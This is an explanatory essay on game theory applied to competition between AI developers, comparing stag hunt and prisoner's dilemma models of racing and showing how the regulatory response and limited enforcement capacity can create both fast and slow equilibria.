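# Multiple Equilibria in AI Competition When Governments Respond

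## Developers, governments and the idea of more than one equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Some of the situations it describes have a single stable outcome, called an equilibrium. Others have multiple equilibria, so the same people, with the same aims and options, can settle into quite different patterns of behaviour. Competition between developers of artificial intelligence (AI) may have multiple equilibria. Each developer considers its rivals and the government when deciding how quickly to build and release stronger systems. An early release can win customers, but it can also bring a fine, a recall or a new licensing law.

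Experts commenting in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, describe both pressures. One view is that market forces will push firms to release models even when they privately think serious harm is probable. Another is that developers will want to avoid an AI counterpart to Three Mile Island, the American nuclear accident of 1979, because they fear the backlash from the public and regulators.

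How much the threat of government action deters a developer may depend on what its rivals do. A regulator may find it easy to punish one company that rushes ahead of a cautious industry, but much harder to punish every company at once. Each developer then has a reason to match the pace it expects from its rivals, whether slow or fast. The central question is therefore whether the same firms, technology and government could produce either a fast industry or a cautious one, depending only on what each firm expects of the others.

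### Best responses and equilibria

Suppose two drivers meet on a road in a country with no traffic law. Each can keep to the left or to the right. If they make the same choice, they pass safely and each gets 1. If they make different choices, they block each other and each gets 0. The first number in each cell is driver A's payoff and the second is driver B's.

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
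| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player's *best response* is the choice that gives it the best outcome, given what it expects the others to do. If A expects B to keep left, A's best response is to keep left too, and likewise for right. An *equilibrium* (in full a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash) is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The driving example has two, everyone on the left and everyone on the right. Drivers' expectations determine which one they settle on, since nothing about the cars or the drivers' tastes favours either. The economist H. Peyton Young defines a convention as an equilibrium that everyone expects in a situation that has more than one.

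Driving on the left and driving on the right are equally good equilibria, but in some games everyone prefers one equilibrium to the other. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) discusses an example from Rousseau in which two hunters each choose between hunting stag and hunting hare. A hare is worth 3, and a hunter can catch one alone. A share of a stag is worth 4, but catching it takes both hunters, and one who tries alone gets nothing. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare, although both hunters prefer the first. If a hunter thinks the other will hunt stag with probability *p*, hunting stag has an expected value of 4*p* and hunting hare has a value of 3, so stag is the better choice only when *p* is above three quarters. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either will therefore hunt hare.

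Economists call choices *strategic complements* when an increase by one player makes an increase more attractive to the others, and *strategic substitutes* when it makes an increase less attractive. The pace of AI development could be either. A rival's launch may threaten to take a developer's customers unless the developer launches too. But it may also exhaust the government's patience, so that the next company to launch faces the consequences of both releases.

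An industry can settle at either all fast or all slow only if developers' speeds are complements, but complements alone are not enough. Suppose going fast gains a developer 1 when its rival is slow and 4 when its rival is fast. A fast rival makes speed more attractive, but the developer gains from going fast either way, so the only equilibrium is for both to go fast. For all fast and all slow to both be equilibria, going fast must lose money when rivals are slow and make money when they are fast. If speeds are instead substitutes, and the effect is strong enough to reverse the best response, one of two developers goes fast and the other goes slow. That game also has two equilibria, since either developer could be the fast one, but in neither do both developers choose the same speed.

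### The contrast with a prisoner's dilemma

Much public argument about AI assumes a different game, the prisoner's dilemma. Two suspects in separate cells each decide whether to confess. Each does better by confessing whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both kept silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general form with four payoffs: the temptation *T* for defecting against a cooperator, the reward *R* when both cooperate, the punishment *P* when both defect, and the sucker's payoff *S* for cooperating against a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. Raising *R* above *T* turns it into a stag hunt.

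The table shows one player's payoffs. The stag hunt payoffs are the ones given above, and the dilemma payoffs come from a later book, *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (Skyrms, 2004).

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate (*R*) | 2 | 4 |
| Only the other player cooperates (*T*) | 3 | 3 |
| Both defect (*P*) | 1 | 3 |
| Only this player cooperates (*S*) | 0 | 0 |

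In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects gets 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defecting is better whatever a player expects the other to do, so the game has only one equilibrium, in which both defect.

The economist Amartya Sen made the same distinction in 1967 for games with many players. As *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* (Hammond, 2008) restates it, an "isolation paradox" is a prisoner's dilemma with more players, while in an "assurance problem" cooperating is the best response if and only if all the others cooperate. If one company were known to be breaking ranks, the others would therefore have no reason to hold back, so a model with two developers probably makes restraint look easier than it would be among ten.

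### What the difference means for policy

If a government fines every defector 1.5 in the dilemma shown in the table, defecting alone yields 1.5 instead of 3, and defecting together yields −0.5 instead of 1, so each player cooperates. If the government withdraws the fine, the original payoffs return and the players defect again, so the fine has to stay for as long as the government wants them to cooperate.

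In the stag hunt, a fine of 3.5 on hare hunting lowers the value of a hare to −0.5, which is less than the 0 that a lone stag hunter gets, so both hunters choose the stag. This time the government can withdraw the fine once each hunter expects the other to hunt the stag, because a shared stag is worth 4 to each of them and a hare is worth only 3 without the fine. The temporary fine has moved the players from one equilibrium to the other.

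Sweden moved from one equilibrium to another on 3 September 1967, when the whole country switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. According to Baldwin's *Sweden changes to right-hand driving*, the government bore most of the cost. The expense was in the changeover, because once everyone else drove on the right, no driver stood to gain by going back.

Outside help may be necessary because a market may not reach the better equilibrium by itself. Hoff (2000), in *Beyond Rosenstein-Rodan*, a survey of why poor economies stay poor, points out that when the return to an activity rises steeply with the number of people doing it, a low and a high equilibrium can both exist, and market forces do not tend to move an economy from the worse to the better. Help can also take forms other than money or punishment. Research on social norms by Nyborg and colleagues, summarised by the Stockholm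 Resilience Centre (2016), suggests that policy can work by giving people reasons to revise what they expect of others. The summary's warning that approval and disapproval have less influence on unobservable behaviour matters for AI.

A push can also be too small to have a lasting effect. In the experiments that Skyrms describes, groups played the stag hunt repeatedly with changing partners. Some groups ended up all hunting stag and others all hunting hare, depending on the mix of choices at the start. With his payoffs, the dividing line is at 75 per cent stag hunters, so the effect of a campaign that raised their share from 20 to 60 per cent would not last. A government also has to know roughly where the line is. Pande (2007) studied an investment game with several equilibria and a government that rewards or taxes people according to their income. Arbitrarily small errors in the government's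 knowledge of the point at which investing starts to pay could stop it from guaranteeing the high-investment outcome. That result concerns one type of incentive scheme, but it is a good reason not to treat coordination problems as the easy case.

A stable equilibrium is not necessarily a good one. For example, a slow equilibrium that suits the developers could leave the public waiting for useful products.

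### Which game describes AI?

Writers disagree about which game describes AI competition, and most have had rival countries in mind rather than companies under one government. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing towards artificial general intelligence as a prisoner's dilemma, then rejects that case. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI systems, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt, so on this reading the same developers could be playing both games at once.

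A good part of the dispute depends on *q*, the chance that the winner loses control of its own system. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* gives each side 0 if neither builds superintelligence. Let winning be worth *W* and disaster −*D*. Building while the other side holds back is then worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is positive only when *q* is below *W*/(*W* + *D*), or 10 per cent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. Below that threshold, the game is a prisoner’s dilemma. Above it, the game is a stag hunt. Building then has a negative expected value if the rival holds back, but it still makes sense if the rival is also building, because it replaces certain defeat with an even chance of victory. The essay argues that in a stag hunt a treaty strictly speaking needs no enforcement, and the hard part is verification and assurance.

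Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find a similar zone with a different method. They calculate two thresholds for each of two states. The first is how harmful a loss of control must be for the state to pause if its rival also pauses. The second is how harmful it must be for the state to pause even if its rival races. When the harm lies between these thresholds for both states, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable.

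The closest model of companies is in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026). Two profit-seeking firms choose their speed of development at each moment, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms can either always race or keep pace with safety. Which of these is an equilibrium depends on the risk, a suitable average of the hazard during a race, and on two rates: α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. Only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), and only keeping pace with safety is one when the risk is above (1 − *g*)α. Between those values, both are equilibria. This range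 has width (1 − *g*)β, so it exists only because each firm's progress lowers the other's profit.

In one worked example, the firms are inside the band and the leader considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival will race regardless, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit flow by slowing and 0.3448 by racing at once. Slowing is the better choice if the rival will match the leader's restraint, even though the technology and profits are the same.

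Fudenberg and Koh leave the government out. When their firms hold back, it is because a disaster would ruin them too. A government could give even developers who think disaster unlikely a reason for restraint, and the theory of repeated games suggests how. Skyrms takes the dilemma in the table above and supposes that after each round there is a 60 per cent chance of another. A player can cooperate until the other defects, then defect for ever. Two players who both follow this plan earn 5 each on average, while someone who always defects earns 4.5 against it. Two constant defectors earn 2.5 each, and a player who follows the plan against a constant defector earns 1.5. These payoffs make a stag hunt, so the prospect of a later response has turned a game with one equilibrium into a game with two. A government that reacts to developers' choices also attaches later consequences to them, although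 it has its own aims and limits.

### Players, moves and instruments

The players are the developers, two in the simplest version, and one government. Each developer chooses a fast or a slow pace without knowing for certain what the other has chosen. The government then learns something about what they did, perhaps late and perhaps wrongly, and picks from a short list of instruments:

- It can fine a developer, which takes away some of the profit from speed after the event.
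- It can delay a release, for instance by demanding more tests.
- It can license, so that a developer needs permission before it deploys.
- It can recall a system that is already in use.
- It can do nothing.

To delay or license a system, a government must know about it before its release. It can impose fines and recalls afterwards, but by then customers may rely on the product. The *regulatory response* is the rule or habit that determines how likely and how severe intervention is, given what developers do. Developers care about the response they expect, which may differ from what the law says.

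*Observability* means who can see whose actions or capabilities, how accurately and how soon. It can change the outcome even when payoffs stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the stag hunt stops being a problem if one hunter sets out a day earlier and the other can watch, because the second will follow the first to the stag and the first, knowing this, will go. The same change in timing doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, where the second player defects whatever the first has done.

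*Commitment* is the ability to fix a future action in advance, even if carrying it out later goes against the player's interests. *Discretion* means deciding after seeing what developers have done. Suppose a government promises to recall any system released without a licence, but two years later hospitals depend on such a system, and a recall would hurt patients more than the developer. A government with discretion would probably let the system stay, and developers who foresee this will doubt the promise from the start. A government that could bind itself might remove the fast equilibrium, provided it could also see which developers were going fast.

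There appears to be no published model that puts a responding government, several equilibria, observability and commitment together. The parts exist separately, and an analyst can assemble them in this order:

1. Write down what the developers earn with no government present, and see which game they are playing.
2. Add the regulatory response, and find when it makes pace a strategic complement.
3. Find every equilibrium, and judge which of them is likely.
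4. Vary what the developers can see of one another.
5. Vary what the government can see, and allow for what its own actions reveal.
6. Ask whether anyone would believe the promises that the model relies on.
7. Compare the predictions with laboratory experiments and with real events, including the policy disputes of 2026.

The arithmetic in these steps uses one small example with two developers. The example's figures, such as the 10 that each developer earns when both go slowly, are illustrative, not estimates of real profits or fines.

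## The developers' game before the government enters

To find out what a government adds to a market, an analyst first has to solve the market without one. If a model of developers and a regulator has both a fast equilibrium and a slow one, the regulator may be the reason. But some markets have both equilibria without a regulator, as in Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model when risk is in the middle range. An analyst who skipped the first step would attribute both equilibria to the regulation when the market already had them, and redesigning the regulation might then leave the fast equilibrium in place.

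### What "pace" can stand for

Pace can mean the speed of research. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, measures it by the share of a lab's computing power that goes into making stronger models. This measure captures danger that builds up inside a company before customers use the system, including the danger that a lab loses control of a model it never released. Gan's model leaves out most of the ordinary business of selling AI, since its labs earn nothing from customers along the way and receive their whole payoff at the end.

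Other models focus on when developers release a system. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms that have a finished technology and choose only whether to release it now or test it first. The model accounts for market share and for people learning whether a product is safe by using it, but it leaves out any harm from a system that stays in the laboratory.

In a third group of papers, speed comes from taking resources away from safety. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that a country can always accelerate by moving resources out of risk reduction. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, and Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, rely on a similar trade-off. The trade-off gives a clear reason why speed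 is dangerous, but it is an assumption. It is hard to apply to a developer that doubles its spending on both research and safety, because it treats more of one as less of the other.

In the running example, each developer makes a single choice between fast and slow, and the arithmetic is the same under any of these readings. Which reading applies will matter once a government has to observe how fast a developer is going, because it can see a release but usually can't see how a developer divides its research budget.

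### The running example

Two developers each choose a fast or a slow pace. If both are slow, each earns 10. If only one is fast, it takes customers from the other, so it earns 13 and the slow one earns 5. If both are fast, neither gains an advantage, and haste reduces what each earns to 8.

| | B is slow | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is slow** | 10, 10 | 5, 13 |
| **A is fast** | 13, 5 | 8, 8 |

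A gains 3 by going fast, whether B is slow (13 instead of 10) or fast (8 instead of 5). Fast is therefore the best response to either choice, and the only equilibrium is for both developers to go fast. They each get 8 when they could have had 10 if both went slow, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

Each developer's payoff is 10, plus 3 if it is fast and minus 5 if its rival is fast. B's speed therefore changes A's payoff by 5, but A gains 3 from speeding up whether B is fast or slow. In the market alone, the two developers' speeds are therefore neither strategic complements nor strategic substitutes.

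In real markets, a developer's gain from going fast presumably depends on what its rival does. The example rules this out on purpose, so that if the gain does depend on the rival once the government enters, the government must be the cause.

Suppose instead that customers distrust the first product of its kind, so a developer that goes fast alone earns 9 rather than 13. Going fast now earns 1 less than going slow against a slow rival and still earns 3 more against a fast one, so the market has two equilibria. A fine of 0.5 for every fast developer changes these differences to 1.5 less and 2.5 more, and both equilibria remain. Someone who looked only at the version with the fine might well conclude that the fine had produced them.

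### Racing by cutting safety

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues (2016), *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

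A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases it has only made its own system more dangerous, at a cost of ε/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

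*s* = μ/(*en*),

and teams choose complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ = 1 and maximum enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80 per cent. If the two teams' enmity falls by half, they take no risks at all. A higher μ also makes the race safer, because skill then counts for more and cutting corners for less.

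More surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. Take two teams with maximum enmity and μ = 2. If nobody knows anyone's capability, both teams are fully safe. If each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is one third, because a team that knows it is weak makes up for it by taking risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the chance is about 42 per cent. The stronger team wins in that case, but it can take precautions only in proportion to its lead, which is often small. Extra teams usually add to the danger too, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. The reckless teams are then the weak ones, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals.

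Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet in which each team trims its precautions a little in response to the others. Under their assumptions, with two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 1, and when neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, the best response to a completely safe rival is a safety level of about 0.82. The best response to 0.82 is about 0.70, then about 0.62 to 0.70, and so on down to 0.5. Recklessness is therefore a strategic complement in this case.

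Even so, there is only one equilibrium, because each team responds to a change by less than the change itself. If a rival hurries, dropping from 0.5 to 0.3, the best response drops only from 0.5 to about 0.43. Each further round of responses is smaller than the last, so the teams end up at 0.5 wherever they start.

Abraham and colleagues object that the model does not account for the incentives behind the players' investment decisions. In their own game, two countries choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme, and the choice depends mainly on whether the advantage of being first outweighs the risks of hurrying. If it does, the countries are likely to accelerate. Otherwise they may still accelerate, but cooperation between them becomes more stable.

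The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues centers on that second possibility, in which firms race even though they think the race is a bad bet. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises its chance of being the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), while spending on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the firm down. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

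In the model, a firm can expect to profit from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Firms still race above that size, even though achieving AGI then has a negative expected value. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the model's three authors, says in a summary by her policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that firms race because others are racing and a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part.

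A hypothetical example shows how this can be rational. Suppose success is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to anyone else, a catastrophe gives every firm a payoff of −20, and any firm's system has a 40 per cent chance of causing one. The expected payoff from winning is then 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so each firm would prefer that nobody built the system. But if a rival wins, the firm's expected payoff is −0.4 × 20 = −8, so a firm that is sure somebody will build the system would rather build it itself.

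Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because the firms can then devote them to safety as well as capability. A government that restricts computing power in such a market could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous.

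The result most relevant to multiple equilibria is that if one firm can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its rivals slow down too, and every firm may end up better off. The rivals slow down because a firm has less need to sacrifice safety when the others are not pulling ahead. In the terms used here, speeds are strategic complements. The same reasoning might explain why the heads of AI companies ask for regulation while spending billions on development, since a rule that binds everyone relieves the pressure on each of them. It also suggests that a government could make private firms more cautious by competing with a cautious AI project of its own, without any fine or licence.

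### Releasing too early, or waiting for someone else

Choi and colleagues study two firms over two periods. Each firm's technology is unsafe with probability λ. A firm alone in the market earns 1 per period from a safe product. An unsafe product causes an accident, which costs the firm *L* in liability, and the firm then withdraws it. A firm can release its product in the first period, or test it in the first period and decide in the second whether to release it. The tests detect an unsafe product with probability β and never flag a safe one.

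If both firms are in the market, they share it, and each earns half the profit or bears half the liability it would have had alone. But if one firm released a safe product early and its rival arrives later, the early firm keeps a share *k* of the market, which is more than half.

Write *E* for the average first-period result of a firm that releases alone, (1 − λ) − λ*L*. The interesting cases are those in which *E* is negative, so an early release loses money at first. Write *F* for the value of the early firm's advantage. If the two periods count equally, *F* is the probability that both technologies are safe, multiplied by *k* − ½. When tests are perfect, a firm's gain from releasing early is

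- *E* + *F* if its rival waits, and
- *E*/2 + *F* if its rival also releases early.

The advantage is the same in both lines, but the loss is half as large in the second because two firms that release together split the customers and the losses from accidents. An early release is therefore more attractive to a firm when its rival also releases early.

Suppose each technology is unsafe with probability 0.55 and an accident costs as much as a safe product earns, so *E* is −0.10. Suppose also that the technologies resemble each other enough for both to be safe with probability 0.326. If the early firm would keep 75 per cent of the market, *F* is about 0.08, and one firm's total payoffs are these:

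| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm waits** | 0.287 | 0.205 |
| **Firm releases early** | 0.268 | 0.237 |

Each firm does best by doing what it expects the other to do, whether that is waiting or releasing early. This makes the game a stag hunt even without a regulator. Both firms would earn more if they both waited, but neither wants to be the only one waiting, so they can both end up releasing early. Choi and colleagues call this bad equilibrium a race to the bottom driven by the fear of missing out.

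The game has two equilibria only when the first-mover advantage is moderate. Whatever its rival does, each firm does better to wait if the first to release would keep only 60 per cent of the market, and better to release early if it would keep 90 per cent. In the second case, the game is again a prisoner's dilemma. More similar technologies also encourage early release, because they make it more likely that both products are safe, and a head start is worth most when the rival also has a safe product to sell.

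Courts presumably enforce the liability *L*, so government has some role in this model. But *L* is the same whatever the two firms do, and no one sets it after seeing their releases.

The model can also produce the opposite problem, in which firms release too slowly even for their own interests. Suppose the two technologies are so alike that either both are safe or neither is, so one firm's release reveals whether the other's technology is safe. Suppose also that the technology is unsafe with probability 0.6, an accident again costs as much as a safe product earns, the early firm keeps 60 per cent of the market, and the firms' tests detect 70 per cent of unsafe products.

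If one firm released early, the two together would earn 0.20, compared with 0.094 if both waited. But the firm that released early would earn only 0.04, less than the 0.047 it earns when both wait, while the other firm would earn 0.16. So neither goes first, and both give up the information that a release would have provided.

With slightly worse tests, which detect only 60 per cent of unsafe products, waiting together is less attractive and one firm gains by releasing early. The other still wouldn't gain by following. Early releases are now strategic substitutes, and in equilibrium one firm is fast and the other is slow.

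Whether a fast rival encourages a firm to hurry or wait depends largely on what the rival's release reveals. When a firm's own tests are more informative than the rival's experience, it has no reason to wait, and the fear of missing out leads it to release early. AI developers often build on similar methods, so a failure at one company could teach the others a good deal, which favours waiting. But similarity also raises the value of a head start, which favours speed, and Choi and colleagues find that the balance depends on how dangerous the technology is. With a large enough first-mover advantage, moderately risky technology produces a race to the bottom, riskier technology produces too few early releases, and still riskier technology keeps every firm out in the first period, which is also what the firms would choose if they decided jointly.

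### A prize for one lab and a danger for all

Gan's model covers the period in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capability research. A slower lab has accumulated more knowledge about safety by the time it reaches each level of capability, but it also stays at that level longer. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab. Otherwise, one lab wins a commercial prize, and a lab has better odds of winning the earlier it finishes.

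A lab will accept one more month of delay only if that month removes enough danger. Let *V* be the amount by which an extra month lowers the total hazard when all labs slow down together. Let *N* be the number of labs, *r* the monthly discount rate, and π the prize's share of everything the industry stands to earn. κ measures how strongly a head start improves a lab's odds against a rival. With Gan's value of 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies those odds by about 2.5.

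A lab that finishes a month sooner gains *r*, because it gets its money earlier, and κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, because it is more likely to win the prize. Against this it has to set only *V*/*N* of extra hazard, since it is one lab of *N* and the others have not changed their pace. The two sides are equal when

*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

If a rule made all the labs move at the same pace, one of them would win the prize whatever that pace was, so the prize would give them no reason to hurry. A change of pace would then bring the whole of *V*, and the labs would slow down until *V* = *r*. With three labs, *r* at 0.25 per cent and π at one half, a racing lab accepts a month's delay only if it removes 8.3 per cent of hazard, compared with 0.25 per cent under the common rule.

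In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs get through the period in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule they take 69 months, and the chance is 6 per cent. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets κ so that the labs race at that speed. The model's contribution is the comparison with the common rule, which depends on those inputs. If the chance of catastrophe in the race is 25 per cent, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent, a much smaller reduction. If the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race.

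Labs race partly because the prize rewards speed and partly because they disregard the danger they impose on each other. Each cause makes the other worse, so the share of the racing attributed to each depends on which is removed first. If the prize's reward for speed is removed first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the way to its level under the common rule. If each lab is first made to count the whole hazard of its own research, the chance falls to 33 per cent, and removing the reward for speed accounts for only the remaining 39 per cent of the improvement.

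The model also gives results for more competitors and for partial restraint:

- Two labs put 11 per cent of their computing power into research, three put in 50 per cent, and four go to the maximum of 95 per cent. This assumes that the industry's total danger at a given pace does not depend on the number of labs.
- If one of three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the others cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule achieves.
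- If every lab has to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of computing power, the labs respond by racing harder, with 75 per cent in research. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54 per cent. With the same safety share and a common pace, it would be 4 per cent.

Gan uses the last result to assess the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model it can reduce the danger but cannot slow the race. Publishing all capability research immediately would slow the race, because no lab could get ahead. In practice, labs publish with delays and keep some findings to themselves.

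### Does a fast rival make speed more attractive?

A reader can check any model of this kind by calculating what a developer gains by going fast instead of slow, first when its rival is slow and then when its rival is fast. Speeds are complements if the second gain is larger than the first and substitutes if it is smaller. All slow and all fast are both equilibria when the first gain is negative and the second is positive. In the running example, both gains are 3.

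Gan carries out a version of this check for small changes in speed. If *N* labs all move at the same pace and one speeds up slightly, speed becomes more attractive to the others when the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value a lab keeps whether or not it wins. In the main scenario there are three labs and the prize is three times that value, exactly at the threshold, so the effect is zero. With two labs the threshold is zero and speeds are always complements, while with four it is 8 and the same prize makes them substitutes. A model with two developers, such as the running example, may therefore be a poor guide to how a larger industry would respond.

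Two opposing forces produce that result. A faster rival lowers a lab's chance of winning. When there are three or more labs, this reduces how much an extra month's lead would help. But it also leaves the lab with less to lose, so it will accept more risk for a given improvement in its odds. The check holds only for small changes. The other labs don't respond when one lab slows slightly, but they slow somewhat when it slows all the way to the common rule's pace.

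Having less to lose can create two equilibria by itself. Suppose that in the running example a fast developer has a 30 per cent chance of an accident that wipes out its own profit and leaves its rival's untouched. Going fast against a slow rival is then worth 0.7 × 13 = 9.1, which is 0.9 less than the 10 from staying slow. Going fast against a fast rival is worth 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, which is 0.6 more than the 5 from staying slow. The accident is equally likely in both cases, but a developer whose rival has already taken its customers risks a smaller business. The running example leaves out such accidents, so the gain from going fast stays at 3 until a government imposes fines.

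## How the government's response can make fast deployment self-reinforcing

In the running example, each developer gains 3 by going fast, whatever its rival does. Now add a government that can fine a fast developer 10. It will not always do so, because it may miss the offence, lose the case or decide against bringing one. Let p1 be the chance that it fines a developer that goes fast alone, and p2 the chance that it fines each developer when both go fast. A developer's expected gain from going fast instead of slow is then

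- 3 − 10 × p1 if its rival is slow, and
- 3 − 10 × p2 if its rival is fast.

Each gain is positive when the chance of a fine is below 0.3 and negative when it is above 0.3, which leaves four cases.

| | p2 below 0.3 | p2 above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| **p1 below 0.3** | Both fast | One fast, one slow |
| **p1 above 0.3** | Both fast, or both slow | Both slow |

If p1 and p2 are both below 0.3, the developers are still in a prisoner's dilemma. If both are above 0.3, the threat of a fine ends the dilemma and both developers go slow. If p1 is above 0.3 and p2 is below it, each developer does what it expects its rival to do, so the same law can lead to both going slow or both going fast. If p1 is below 0.3 and p2 is above it, a developer benefits from going fast only when its rival goes slow.

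The developers' speeds are strategic complements whenever p1 is larger than p2, but two equilibria also require p1 to be above 0.3 and p2 to be below it. If p1 is 0.9 and p2 is 0.5, for example, a fast rival makes speed less costly, but speed still loses money, so both developers stay slow. The 0.3 threshold is 3 divided by the fine, so a fine of 20 would lower it to 0.15.

Nobody can observe p1 in either equilibrium. In a slow industry no developer is fined, and in a fast one people see only how the government treats developers that deploy fast together. An observer who sees most of them go unpunished might conclude that the government is lax, although it would harshly punish any developer that deployed fast alone.

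### Models of AI with a government in them

Whether p1 is larger than p2 depends on how governments behave, and research on AI gives little guidance. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points to a growing group of models of AI development and regulation, but none of the published models appears to include a government whose response depends on how fast the whole industry is moving.

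Several papers come close to modeling this effect. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (Zhang, Yue and Fang, 2022) describes regulation as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other chooses its best response. Either the regulator or the company can lead. But the model has only one company, so no rival's speed can change that company's chance of punishment. The paper leaves games with several companies to later work.

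Other models have several companies but fix the rules in advance. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) considers a minimum safety investment for the provider of a language model and, separately, a minimum level of safety for the products that other firms build on the model. Those firms invest less in safety when the provider invests more, because its investment partly replaces theirs.

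*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds that a low minimum safety standard for the company that adapts a general model can make the final product less safe than no standard would, because the general model's developer then puts less effort into safety. Well-chosen minimums can improve safety and leave both companies better off. If the government enforced rules like these with a flat fine and equal success against everyone, p1 and p2 would be equal, and the running example would have only one equilibrium.

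The regulator in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) responds to which models exist, but not to how fast several developers are releasing them. It works out how companies would behave under each rule it could set for a market, then picks the best rule. A new model changes what companies could do, so its release can change the regulator's choice even if nobody ends up using the model.

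Economists of crime and banking have studied in much more depth how a group's behaviour changes the treatment of each member. Work in both fields suggests reasons for p1 to exceed p2.

### An agency with too few investigators

Suppose that an agency has the staff to pursue one case at a time, and that it wins half its cases. A developer that goes fast alone then pays the fine with a chance of 0.5. If both go fast, the agency picks one of them at random, so the chance for each is 0.25. Developer A's expected payoffs are these:

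| | B is slow | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is slow** | 10 | 5 |
| **A is fast** | 8 | 5.5 |

The agency puts the same total effort into enforcement whether one developer goes fast or both do, so each is half as likely to be fined when both go fast. A therefore loses 2 by going fast if B is slow, but gains 0.5 if B is fast. This creates two equilibria, one where both go slow and one where both go fast. At these chances of being fined, any fine between 6 and 12 produces both equilibria. A smaller fine leaves only the fast one, and a larger fine leaves only the slow one.

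Tabarrok (1997), in *A Simple Model of Crime Waves, Riots, and Revolutions*, builds a general version of this argument. People divide their time between crime and lawful work, and each knows the true chance of punishment. That chance falls as total crime rises, because more crime strains the police, congests the courts and fills the prisons. Each person's crime therefore makes everyone else less likely to be punished for theirs. A town with the same people and laws can end up in either a high-crime or a low-crime equilibrium, and a seemingly minor event may determine which.

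Small changes also grow as they spread. If one person in a large population becomes more inclined to crime, that person's own crime rises by almost twice as much as it would if nobody else responded. Total crime rises by *n* times the initial increase, where *n* is the number of people. These figures assume that each person responds to the others almost as strongly as a stable equilibrium allows, and weaker responses would give a smaller multiple.

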